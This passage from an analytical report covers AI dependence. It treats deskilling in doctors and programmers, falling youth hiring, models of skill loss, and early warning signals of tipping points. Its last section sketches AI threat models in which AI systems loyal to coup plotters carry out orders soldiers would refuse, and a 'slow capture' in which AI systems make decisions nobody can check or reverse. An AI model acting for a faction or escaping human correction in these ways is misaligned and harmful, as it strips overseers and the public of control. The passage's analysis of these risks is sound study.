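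It is also unclear how much the missed growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that many of the extra growths found with AI are very small adenomas, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked for a period without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure Norway's national registry uses as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate.

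| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, the team found no significant change in either group's performance after the removal. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Okumura and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which covered three years at a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving. However, gains from ordinary practice over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

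These results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same week, whereas the experienced Norwegians' last measurement period came an average of about four months after their period with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

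If they are right, the Polish figure is the better guide to an outage. When a service fails during the working day, doctors are still used to having its help, and they won't have four months to recover. The effects of a permanent withdrawal would be more like those in the Norwegian trial.

Aviation researchers have had longer to study which skills fade. In 2014 Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. If AI users are similar, the judgement needed for a task will fade before the routine skills do, and a simple test of the routine skills would not detect the loss.

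### Learning with the answer available

Experienced doctors and pilots learned their work before the automation arrived, but beginners who start with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

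The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which Shen and Tamkin equate to two grades, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working and learned by fixing them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal.

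| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

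The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with. The experiment also lasted only about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect newer AI agents, which require less of the user than a chat window does, to leave people with even less understanding.

Later work with students supports this. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. The AI group scored higher on their code (89% against 69%) but remembered less of the content on a quiz straight afterwards (41% against 53%). The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI group had learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster.

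The harm depends on the design of the tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial of 839 Turkish secondary school students learning mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. This is consistent with the finding that customer-support workers kept their faster pace when their AI assistant went down. AI can teach people a skill or let them avoid learning it, and an organisation will not know which is happening until it tests them without the AI.

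### Fewer beginners

People who are never hired for a job don't get the chance to learn it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month to track employment by age and by how much of each occupation's work AI can do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, and a year earlier this gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

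The decline comes from firms hiring fewer young people, since the rate at which young workers leave jobs exposed to AI has also fallen. It is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, and does not appear where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. This pattern makes human skill, a slow variable, hard to monitor, because an employer would check the number of experienced workers, which still looks healthy.

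Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google pointed to interest rates. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes it. Education is a more serious challenge. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces that to about 9 points, and with further controls it is no longer clearly different from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that education may be a rival explanation or the way AI has its effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The gap is also larger in their payroll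 data than in national surveys.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. According to the Stanford institute SIEPR, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests another cause there.

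### How fast the skilled share falls

A simple model shows how slowly all this would become visible. Suppose everyone in an office can do a task unaided when the AI arrives. Each year 8% of the staff leave, skilled or not, and the office replaces them. Because the AI is always there, three quarters of the new staff never learn to do the task without it. The skilled share *s* then changes at the rate

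$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 0.08 \times 0.25 - 0.08\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(t) = 0.25 + 0.75\,e^{-0.08t}$$

where *t* is in years. The share is 75% after five years and 59% after ten, crossing 60% after about 9.5 years, and it drifts towards 25%. The office's normal output does not change at any point.

Suppose the managers notice at 60% and insist that every new recruit learn the task fully. The unskilled share now shrinks by 8% a year as people leave, so

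$$s(t) = 1 - 0.4\,e^{-0.08t}$$

and the office needs ln 2 / 0.08, or nearly nine years, to get back to 80%. During most of a decade in which it is doing everything right, it remains badly exposed to an outage.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out skill loss through disuse and the retraining of existing staff, both of which strongly affect the timing. If another 5% of skilled staff lose their skill each year because they do not use it, the skilled share falls to 60% after about five years instead of nine and a half. If managers retrain 10% of the unskilled staff each year as well as all new recruits, the return to 80% takes less than four years.

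A fall in recruitment affects a profession in the same gradual way. If a profession permanently takes in 19% fewer beginners and 8% of its members leave each year, it will eventually be 19% smaller, but after five years it will have shrunk by only about 6%.

Unlike the lake, the office in this model can always recover, because training never becomes less effective. That may be too optimistic, since beginners learn largely from skilled colleagues. Suppose proper training is possible only while at least half the staff are skilled, and below that level three quarters of recruits fail to learn, however much training managers order. The office falls below half after about 14 years, and ordering full training then no longer restores the skill. It would have to hire teachers from outside. One office could probably find them, but a country might not if all its offices had lost the skill in the same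 years. This threshold is a conjecture, but the same kind of feedback makes a lake hard to restore, and the risk is a good reason to act early.

### Skills that nobody needs back

People often lose skills without harm. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and letting pupils use calculators did not cause a disaster. Keeping office staff fluent in every task that machines have taken over would waste a lot of money.

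Calculators are unusually safe to depend on. They do not all fail at once, a broken one is easily replaced, no company can switch them off remotely, and their answers are right, so their users hardly need a human fallback. Satellite navigation is easier to disrupt. The US Navy stopped teaching new officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then brought the training back about ten years later, partly because satellite navigation had come to look less dependable, since an enemy could jam the signals.

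A lost skill matters when the work cannot wait, when the AI and its substitutes could fail together, or when a person has to catch the AI's mistakes. A company that uses AI to draft birthday greetings meets none of these conditions. A colonoscopy can usually wait a day or two, but doctors still need to notice what the software misses.

Working without AI to keep a skill can also lead to worse results. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% without it. If they worked unaided one day in five to stay in practice, they would miss polyps in about 1.5 more patients out of every 100. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they would not miss more polyps by practising without it.

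Where a fallback is needed, the length of the outage determines how many skilled people are enough. Take again the office that receives 80 cases an hour and falls into a growing backlog once 200 cases are waiting. Suppose a fully skilled staff could handle 75 cases an hour by hand, and unskilled staff none. With a skilled share *s*, the backlog grows by 80 − 75*s* cases an hour. To get through an outage of *T* hours, the office needs

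$$s \ge \frac{80 - 200/T}{75}$$

The last column of the table uses the first version of the model, in which the share falls because recruits do not learn.

| Outage to survive | Skilled share needed | Years until the office falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 40% | 20 |
| 8 hours | 73% | 5.5 |
| 12 hours | 84% | 2.9 |
| 24 hours | 96% | 0.8 |

A skilled share of 60% is therefore more than enough for a four-hour outage but far too low for one lasting a full day. Beyond 40 hours, even a fully skilled staff would fall too far behind, and the office would need extra people or permission to drop some of its work. The numbers would differ for other functions, but any organisation that knows its workload and its limit can do this calculation.

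### Skill as a criterion

Slow variables are easier to measure in advance than modularity. The Polish centres in effect measured unaided skill every week, because the AI was off on some days. Other organisations could switch AI off for a random tenth of their cases and compare the results, which would reveal more than a yearly shutdown exercise that everyone prepares for. They would have to watch for cheating. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, after a stricter warning, about a quarter did.

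The level of human skill an office needs depends on how long an outage it should survive, as the table shows, and someone has to choose that length. This is easier than choosing a safe modularity score, because managers and voters can understand what a day without a service means. These levels are only for handling outages. To catch wrong answers, an office may need a few very good people more than many adequate ones.

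The best evidence that a slow variable can predict trouble comes from lakes. From the late 1960s, work by the limnologist Richard Vollenweider let managers use the phosphorus flowing into a lake to estimate how likely it was to turn green with algae. Nothing comparable exists yet for AI. A study could measure how well staff in many organisations work without AI, then check after an outage whether the organisations with more skilled staff lost less work.

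Even without that evidence, slow variables are probably the most useful of these concepts for planning. An organisation has hours to react to an outage but years to react to a falling intake of beginners, if somebody is counting them and has decided in advance at what number to act.

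## Early warning signals of critical transitions

Counting beginners or measuring phosphorus is useful only to someone who already knows which slow variable matters. Early warning signals might work without that knowledge. Some systems recover from small shocks more slowly as they approach a threshold, and this changes the normal fluctuations in things people already record, such as the greenness of a lake or the number of cases waiting in an office. If the change were reliable, a manager could notice that a function had become fragile without knowing why.

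### Why recovery slows near a threshold

When a hollow is about to disappear, its floor is almost flat, so a nudged ball rolls back slowly. Scientists call this critical slowing down. In the fish model, suppose pollution makes it harder for fish to find mates and raises the threshold *A* from 40 to 80, while nothing else changes. The distance to the threshold shrinks from 60 fish to 20, and the recovery rate falls from 0.3 a year to 0.05. Recovery also slows in the lake model. As the phosphorus inflow rises from 0.055 to 0.080, the water's recovery rate after a small extra dose falls from 0.30 to 0.09.

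Few records contain one clean nudge followed by a quiet recovery. Small shocks arrive all the time, so researchers infer the recovery rate from the fluctuations. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the system's distance from normal in week *t*, and *λ* its weekly recovery rate. If no new shocks came, a share *α* of the distance would remain after a time Δ*t*. Each week also adds a random shock of typical size *σ*:

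$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + \sigma \varepsilon_t, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$$

Here *ε<sub>t</sub>* is a random number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, unrelated to earlier ones. Autocorrelation is the correlation between one week's distance and the next week's. It equals *α*, because a share *α* of the old distance carries over and the new shock has nothing to do with it. The variance *V* has two sources: the part that carries over contributes *α*²*V*, and the new shock contributes *σ*². In a steady state the two must add up to *V* again, so

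$$V = \alpha^2 V + \sigma^2 \quad \text{and therefore} \quad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

If *λ* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a week, *α* rises from 0.61 to 0.90 and the variance from 1.6*σ*² to 5.5*σ*². The variance rises because each shock has barely begun to fade when the next arrives, even though the shocks are no bigger. For continuous records, *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the variance as *σ*²/2*λ*, which grows without limit as *λ* nears zero.

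The formula also shows how the signals can mislead. Bigger shocks raise the variance without any loss of resilience, and researchers need the autocorrelation to distinguish the two causes. No single level of *α* is safe for all systems, since fast-breeding fish have a lower *α* than slow-breeding fish with the same threshold. A reading is therefore informative only when compared with earlier readings of the same system.

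### Yeast, a lake and Pueblo villages

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) created a survival threshold in laboratory yeast. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside the cell and share the product with their neighbours, so a dense population grows faster than a sparse one. Each day the team moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh food, and a smaller fraction acted like a higher death rate. They tested many starting densities under eight death rates. When they moved one part in 250, every population survived. Between one part in 500 and one in 1,600, a population survived only if it started above a critical density, and at harsher rates every population died. A one-day dose of salt then killed the cultures nearer the threshold and spared the others, which directly showed the loss of ecological resilience.

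The team followed at least 46 copies of each population for five days to look for warning signals. The standard deviation of the population density more than doubled as the populations approached the threshold, and the rise became substantial at a dilution of about 1,000, well before the collapse. Fluctuations that had faded in less than two days now lasted more than a week, so the recovery rate fell from above 0.5 per day to below 0.14. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that other researchers had proposed as a signal, did not change. The experiment is the cleanest evidence for the theory, but it relied on many copies of each population, which are not available to someone monitoring a country.

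The year before, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea on a whole lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish. Over two summers they added 42 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish, to the 39 already there. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass. The team compared it with a neighbouring lake that bass already dominated, measuring the algae in both daily for three summers. By August 2010 the two lakes had become alike. More than a year earlier, the variance of the algae in the altered lake had climbed far above its neighbour's, and for several weeks the recovery rate was close to zero.

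The comparison lake makes it unlikely that the weather produced these signals, but they appeared when the change was already under way. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped it. They had also arranged ideal conditions, pushing the lake slowly toward its threshold and measuring it frequently. They warn that the signals may fail when a system is forced across its threshold too fast.

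The nearest thing to evidence from a whole society comes from the Pueblo peoples of what is now the southwestern United States. Archaeologists have used tree rings to date the timber in their buildings and count the trees felled each year over eight centuries. Several times in that period, people abandoned settlements and changed their pottery, architecture and rituals within a short time. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) examined the building booms before five such breaks. They removed the long-term trend and calculated the autocorrelation in a moving window, usually of 60 years. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before four of the five breaks. When they compared the trends with 1,000 randomised versions of each record, the probability of such a set of trends arising by chance was 0.0038.

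Bad harvests alone do not explain the breaks, because equally bad years had passed without one. Scheffer and colleagues think that the communities had become slower to recover from disturbances as inequality, shortages and violence grew. No clear signal preceded the last and most dramatic break, when the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. Scheffer and colleagues attribute that break to drought and other outside pressures, but say the record for that period may be too short to show a trend. Someone using the method at the time would have been warned of the four earlier breaks but not the largest one. A typical reading also needed 60 years of data, about fifteen times as long as ChatGPT has been public.

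### Signals without an approaching threshold

The Pueblo records all end in a break because the team chose records that did. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that selecting records this way can create apparent warning signals. The title refers to a trial in which a prosecutor argued that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description. California's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968, since a city of millions may contain several innocent people who match. Similarly, among many stable systems a few will collapse by chance, and those few look different beforehand from the ones that don't.

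Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population with a threshold and held conditions constant, so nothing was bringing the threshold closer. The population still died out in 266 runs. Variance and autocorrelation often rose just before these collapses, much as they would in a system losing resilience. This happens because a population can cross the threshold by chance only through an unusual string of losses, during which each observation resembles the last and lies far from the average. When Boettiger and Hastings instead fitted an explicit model of an approaching threshold, they got no false alarms in the 266 runs.

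The yeast and lake experiments avoid the problem because the researchers caused the change themselves and had comparisons that did not collapse. The Pueblo study avoids only part of it, since randomised records guard against trends that arise by chance but not against the effect of looking only at booms that ended badly. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compared two cases from the same region with different endings. Settlement sizes became much more variable before both the violent break-up at Mesa Verde and a peaceful reorganisation among the Zuni, though the variation at Mesa Verde was greater. Even a true signal may therefore mean only that a society is about to change, not that the change will be violent.

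Stock markets offer a test with far more data. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, analysed 115 years of daily prices in the Dow Jones index of American shares. Autocorrelation hardly rose before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but variance rose strongly before all four. The formula gives this pattern when *σ* grows and *α* stays constant. They concluded that growing shocks probably caused the crashes, and that slower recovery from shocks did not.

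Rising variance might still be a useful warning, whatever its cause. It gave 16 strong signals over the 115 years, and nine of them preceded a major or minor crisis. The other seven were false alarms, five of them between 1945 and 1970. Two of the nine began three and five years before the crash, so an investor who sold at every signal would have seen a crisis within a year only seven times out of 16.

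### Records from lakes and beehives

These studies mostly began with a known collapse and looked backwards, whereas a manager has many systems to watch and doesn't know which will fail. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the manager's situation by including plankton that had not collapsed. The study used long records from nine lakes around the world and first tested how many of the abrupt changes in them were critical transitions. A change counted if it was sudden, responded to a gradual change in conditions, left the plankton in a distinct second state, and followed a different path on the way back. Only four of the 18 communities (plant and animal plankton in each lake) met these criteria.

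O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the signals could distinguish plankton heading for a critical transition from other plankton. The best methods, which pool the fluctuations of many species, were right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, and the margins of error include 50%. The most common method, which follows one species through a moving window, was right only 29% of the time on yearly data. These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers tried many ways of cleaning the data and kept the one that helped each method most.

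O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated data to recognize when a system is approaching a threshold. It was right about 41% of the time. With raw monthly data, it caught 92% of the plankton series heading for a transition but correctly cleared only 20% of the others. A version that first rescaled the data caught 12% and cleared 77%. EWSNet's developers recommend further training on data that resemble the system of interest, but O'Brien and colleagues skipped this step to test it as a general tool. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes machine-learning detectors as successful on artificial data but scarcely tested on real data. Further training would be difficult for AI dependence because no society has a set of past collapses to train a network on.

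In November 2026, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues reported a similar result for honeybees in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. They used temperature records, taken every 20 minutes, from ten hives in northern Italy. Five hives were infested with mites and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers had treated the other five. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy hives too.

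To measure this, the team scored each indicator by the chance that it ranks a hive that later failed above one that survived, so a coin toss would score 0.5. On daily data, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. On more detailed data, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. Average temperature scored highest on both, at 0.57 and 0.66, because bees in a failing colony keep the hive less warm. Ten hives are too few to settle the exact scores, but the team's simulations are consistent with these weak results. In the simulations, a year of data produced no lasting signal at any sampling rate, and even frequent sampling needed about 1,600 days to produce one.

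Some researchers are more hopeful about particular systems. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, identifies shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the most reason to expect the signals. It describes a lake whose sediments record "flickering", in which the water swung between clear and murky years before it turned murky for good. Flickering means that ordinary shocks are already pushing the system into its other state and back. In an office, it might be a service that repeatedly switches to emergency procedures and back to normal.

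In a system with many parts, only some combinations of them lose resilience as a threshold nears, so someone who measures the stable parts can miss the change. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) therefore warns against taking a missing signal as evidence that the threshold is far away. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), both indicators can also rise in a system with no threshold if the shocks themselves begin to last longer. AI outages that lasted several hours instead of one would have this effect on the work of offices that use the service.

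### Predicting the date of a collapse

Some researchers have also used the signals to estimate when a system will cross a threshold. The best-known case concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2037 to 2109. They acknowledged that the estimate depended on their model being roughly correct.

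Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same method to other sea-temperature datasets and to other ways of inferring the strength of the current from them. The predicted dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700. The researchers also applied the method to 10,000 simulated records from a system that has no threshold. It returned a date every time, because it assumes that a collapse is coming and estimates only when it will happen.

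Part of the trouble came from the records. Early measurements cover little of the ocean, and the compilers of one dataset filled the gaps with values close to the average. Better measurements therefore account for some of the apparent rise in variance. Records of AI services have the same weakness. If a company starts to list small incidents on its status page, its service will look more erratic even if nothing else has changed.

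Ben-Yami and colleagues still think the signals can show whether a system has become less stable, which takes fewer assumptions than predicting the date of a transition. But even this is in doubt for the Atlantic circulation, because variance and autocorrelation did not rise consistently in the centuries before the circulation collapsed in a climate model, according to *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether such simulated collapses are lasting shifts between two states or responses that would eventually reverse.

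### Why fast AI adoption is a hard case

The theory describes a system that fluctuates around a normal level while something slowly erodes its resilience, but AI use has been growing. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled roughly every seven months between late 2023 and mid-2025. To study the fluctuations, a researcher would first have to subtract this growth, and the result would depend on how the trend was fitted. A trend that is too stiff leaves some growth in the data, which makes neighbouring weeks look alike and raises the autocorrelation, while one that is too flexible removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

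The records are also short. The standard error of an estimate of *α* from *n* observations is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha^2}{n}}$$

With 50 weekly observations and a true *α* of 0.61, the standard error is about 0.11, so a reading could easily be as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.8. Comparing readings from two successive years could just about detect a fall in the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.1 a week, but would probably not detect a fall to 0.3, which raises *α* only to 0.74.

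Technology companies log events every second, but precision depends mainly on how many separate recoveries a record contains, and logging more often doesn't add any. For a recovery rate of 0.5 a week, at which a shock takes about two weeks to fade, continuous recording over the same 50 weeks would cut the error on the rate only from about 0.19 to 0.14. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, which also used yeast, reports that the problem gets worse near the threshold, where noise obscures more of the signal and researchers have to observe for longer. Few AI products stay the same for long enough to be measured this way. A provider may replace its model several times in 50 weeks, and each replacement can change how people work with the product.

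Some shifts give no warning because they are caused by an outside shock, such as a government order or a company's decision to withdraw a model, and not by a gradual loss of resilience. Nobody could have predicted Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT from records of Italian programmers' work. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that systems that cross a threshold purely by chance also give no early warning.

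### When change is too fast to follow

A system can also fail when no threshold comes closer and no large shock arrives, because its conditions change faster than it can adapt. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping. In their simplest model, the system's normal state moves at a steady speed *v*, and the system closes its distance from that state at a rate *λ*. It therefore trails behind by *v*/*λ*, and it stops following altogether if this lag exceeds a radius *R*:

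$$\frac{v}{\lambda} > R$$

Suppose a group of hospitals needs people to check what its AI produces, and the number it needs grows as it uses more AI. Each month it fills 10% of the shortfall. Once it is 40 people short, checking breaks down because the overworked checkers begin to resign. If the need rises by 3 people a month, the shortfall settles at 3/0.1 = 30, so the group copes however large the need becomes. If the need rises by 5 a month, the shortfall grows towards 50 and passes 40 after about 16 months, when the need has grown by 80. At 3 a month, the need takes about 11 months longer to grow by 80, and checking doesn't break down. The critical rate is *λR*, where *λ* is the fraction of the shortfall filled each month and *R* is the shortfall at which checking breaks down. In this example it is 0.1 × 40 = 4 people a month.

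The warning sign of the breakdown is the shortfall of checkers, which the hospitals can count if they know how many they need. Critical slowing down would not reveal it, because the recovery rate stays at 0.1 and the autocorrelation of the monthly fluctuations stays at 0.90 until the breakdown.

The simple formula can overestimate the critical speed, because many systems are pulled back to equilibrium less strongly the further they move from it. In one example that Ashwin and colleagues work out exactly, the true critical speed is a quarter of the formula's value when *R* is taken as the distance to the threshold. Comparing how fast an organisation is handing work to AI with how fast it can train people would still be useful. Nobody has measured *R* for a hospital or a tax office, so it is unknown whether AI adoption has come near a critical speed anywhere.

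Rate-induced tipping also explains why the usual signals work only when the driver changes slowly. They are based on how a system fluctuates around its normal state. If that state moves before the system can settle, the fluctuations mostly reflect the system's lag behind it.

### Timing recovery from small interruptions

*Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* describes how researchers can disturb a system slightly and time its return instead of waiting for random shocks. An office can do this by switching its AI off for an hour and measuring how long the extra backlog takes to clear. Repeating this every few months would show whether recovery is slowing, with no need to estimate an autocorrelation.

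The office in the earlier example receives 80 cases an hour and can handle 100 with AI or 60 without. Once 200 cases are waiting, its backlog keeps growing. The table shows what a one-hour interruption would reveal if one feature of the office changed.

| Change | Time to clear the backlog from one hour without AI | Longest outage the office survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 95 cases arrive an hour | 7 hours | 5.7 hours |
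| Staff can handle only 40 an hour by hand | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| The growing backlog starts at 100 cases | 1 hour | 5 hours |

The test gives a strong warning when the office is close to its capacity and a weaker one when its staff lose skill. It gives no warning when the public becomes less patient, although that halves the longest outage the office can survive.

### Records worth testing

Online platforms and groups of AI agents change quickly and leave detailed logs, so they are natural places to try the signals. Simulated rumours give some idea of what to expect. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) found that autocorrelation rises as a rumour approaches the point at which it can spread widely. Autocorrelation was also high in a range where the rumour was barely changing, so a high reading alone could mislead. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving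 Networks* applies the theory to cooperation within changing networks, which is closer to the case of AI agents that work together.

Several kinds of record might be worth testing for AI dependence.

| Record | What slower recovery might warn of | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases waiting in an office, by hour | A backlog that staff cannot clear after the next outage | A seasonal rush |
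| New trading programs released on Ethereum after each AI disruption | Developers who can no longer work without AI | Quieter markets |
| Share of AI answers that staff correct after a faulty update | Staff who no longer check | Errors that are harder to spot |
| Messages between AI agents that repeat a planted mistake | Errors that spread faster than agents correct them | A new model or a longer memory |

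The Ethereum record is the easiest place to start, because the data are public and Wu's registry lists hundreds of disruptions. Splitting the disruptions by quarter would show whether releases take longer to return to normal than in early 2025, but it would also widen an already wide margin of error.

Proverbio and colleagues separate three requirements that researchers often merge: the system must be capable of the kind of shift that produces the signals, the available data must be good enough to show them, and the signals must predict which systems fail. Finding a slowdown would not by itself meet the third requirement. For AI dependence, a fair test of that requirement would start with several hundred offices before any of them had failed. The researchers would choose the indicator, the alarm level and the definition of failure in advance, perhaps counting an outage as a failure if output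 had not recovered within a month. They would then follow every office, including those that never got into trouble. The signal would also have to predict failure better than simpler measures such as the average backlog, since average temperature outperformed the theoretical indicators in the beehives.

How accurate a signal must be depends on the cost of acting on it. Suppose retraining an office's staff costs $20,000 and halves the chance of a failure that would cost $500,000. Retraining the flagged offices saves money on average if more than 8% of them would fail without it. Suppose also that 20 of 1,000 offices are going to fail, and the signal flags 14 of them. If it also flags a fifth of the healthy offices, there are 210 alarms and under 7% are real, so acting on them loses money. If it flags only a tenth of the healthy offices, there are 112 alarms and 12.5% are real, so acting on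 them saves money even though most are false.

A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) recommends plotting this trade-off before relying on a signal. Even in simulations that matched the theory, Boettiger and Hastings found that variance and autocorrelation could not always distinguish a deteriorating system from a stable one. Until these signals perform better in tests on real offices, an organisation would learn more from timing its recovery after an hour without AI than from measuring the autocorrelation of its logs.

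## Capture and the resilience of bad arrangements

Capture can happen without interrupting any service, so it may look like stability. Undesirable states, such as dictatorship, monopoly or regional poverty, can be as resilient as desirable ones, such as a clear lake.

### Traps that last

In *Towards a Bridging Concept for Undesirable Resilience in Social-Ecological Systems*, Dornelles and colleagues (2020) pointed out that most researchers try to strengthen resilience, although some harmful arrangements last because they are resilient. Different disciplines study such arrangements under different names, and the paper proposes "lock-in" as a shared term.

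Helen Allison and Richard Hobbs described a lock-in of this kind in 2004, in the wheat and sheep country of Western Australia. Farmers there had cleared most of the native vegetation, whose deep roots kept the groundwater low. Wheat uses less water, so the groundwater rose and carried salt into the soil. The damage was obvious for decades, but farming went on in much the same way because markets, government policy and the farmers' investments supported it.

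Poverty can also be resilient. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni et al., 2022) followed households in rural Bangladesh after a charity gave poor women livestock. Households that the gift lifted above a certain level of assets went on to acquire more, while those still below that level slid back. In the ball picture, the gift was a push that had to be large enough to get the ball over the ridge.

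Similar feedbacks could keep a society captured. Staff may forget how to do the work without the captor's system, and records may pile up in a form that only that system reads easily. The captor may spend its revenue on lobbyists, and officials may end up asking the captor's own AI whether to renew the contract. These are conjectures, but each feedback would make leaving harder each year. Ending the capture might then take more than removing whatever first allowed it, just as cutting phosphorus back to its old level does not clear a murky lake.

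### Four possible captors

Defences against one kind of captor can leave a society open to another.

| Captor | What capture might look like | What would help | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier | It raises prices or dictates terms, and its customers stay | Rival suppliers | A government with power over all of them |
| A government | It orders suppliers to refuse or spy on certain users | Suppliers in other countries, or AI on the user's own machines | The user's own government |
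| A faction | It uses AI to do what soldiers or officials would refuse to do | Rules that require several people to approve each use | A faction that includes those people |
| AI systems | They make decisions that nobody can check or reverse | Staff who can still do the work | Pressure to cut those staff |

A country that builds one national AI system is safer from foreign governments and companies, but it also gives a domestic faction a single system to seize. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to take power without the cooperation that such groups have always needed. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building, and AI systems loyal to the plotters might not refuse such an order.

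Capture by AI systems can happen without hostile intent. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the term "slow capture" for a loss of control that takes years, as critical sectors come to depend on AI while people lose their skills and oversight weakens. Slow capture would be harder to notice than an overthrow.

### Gradual disempowerment

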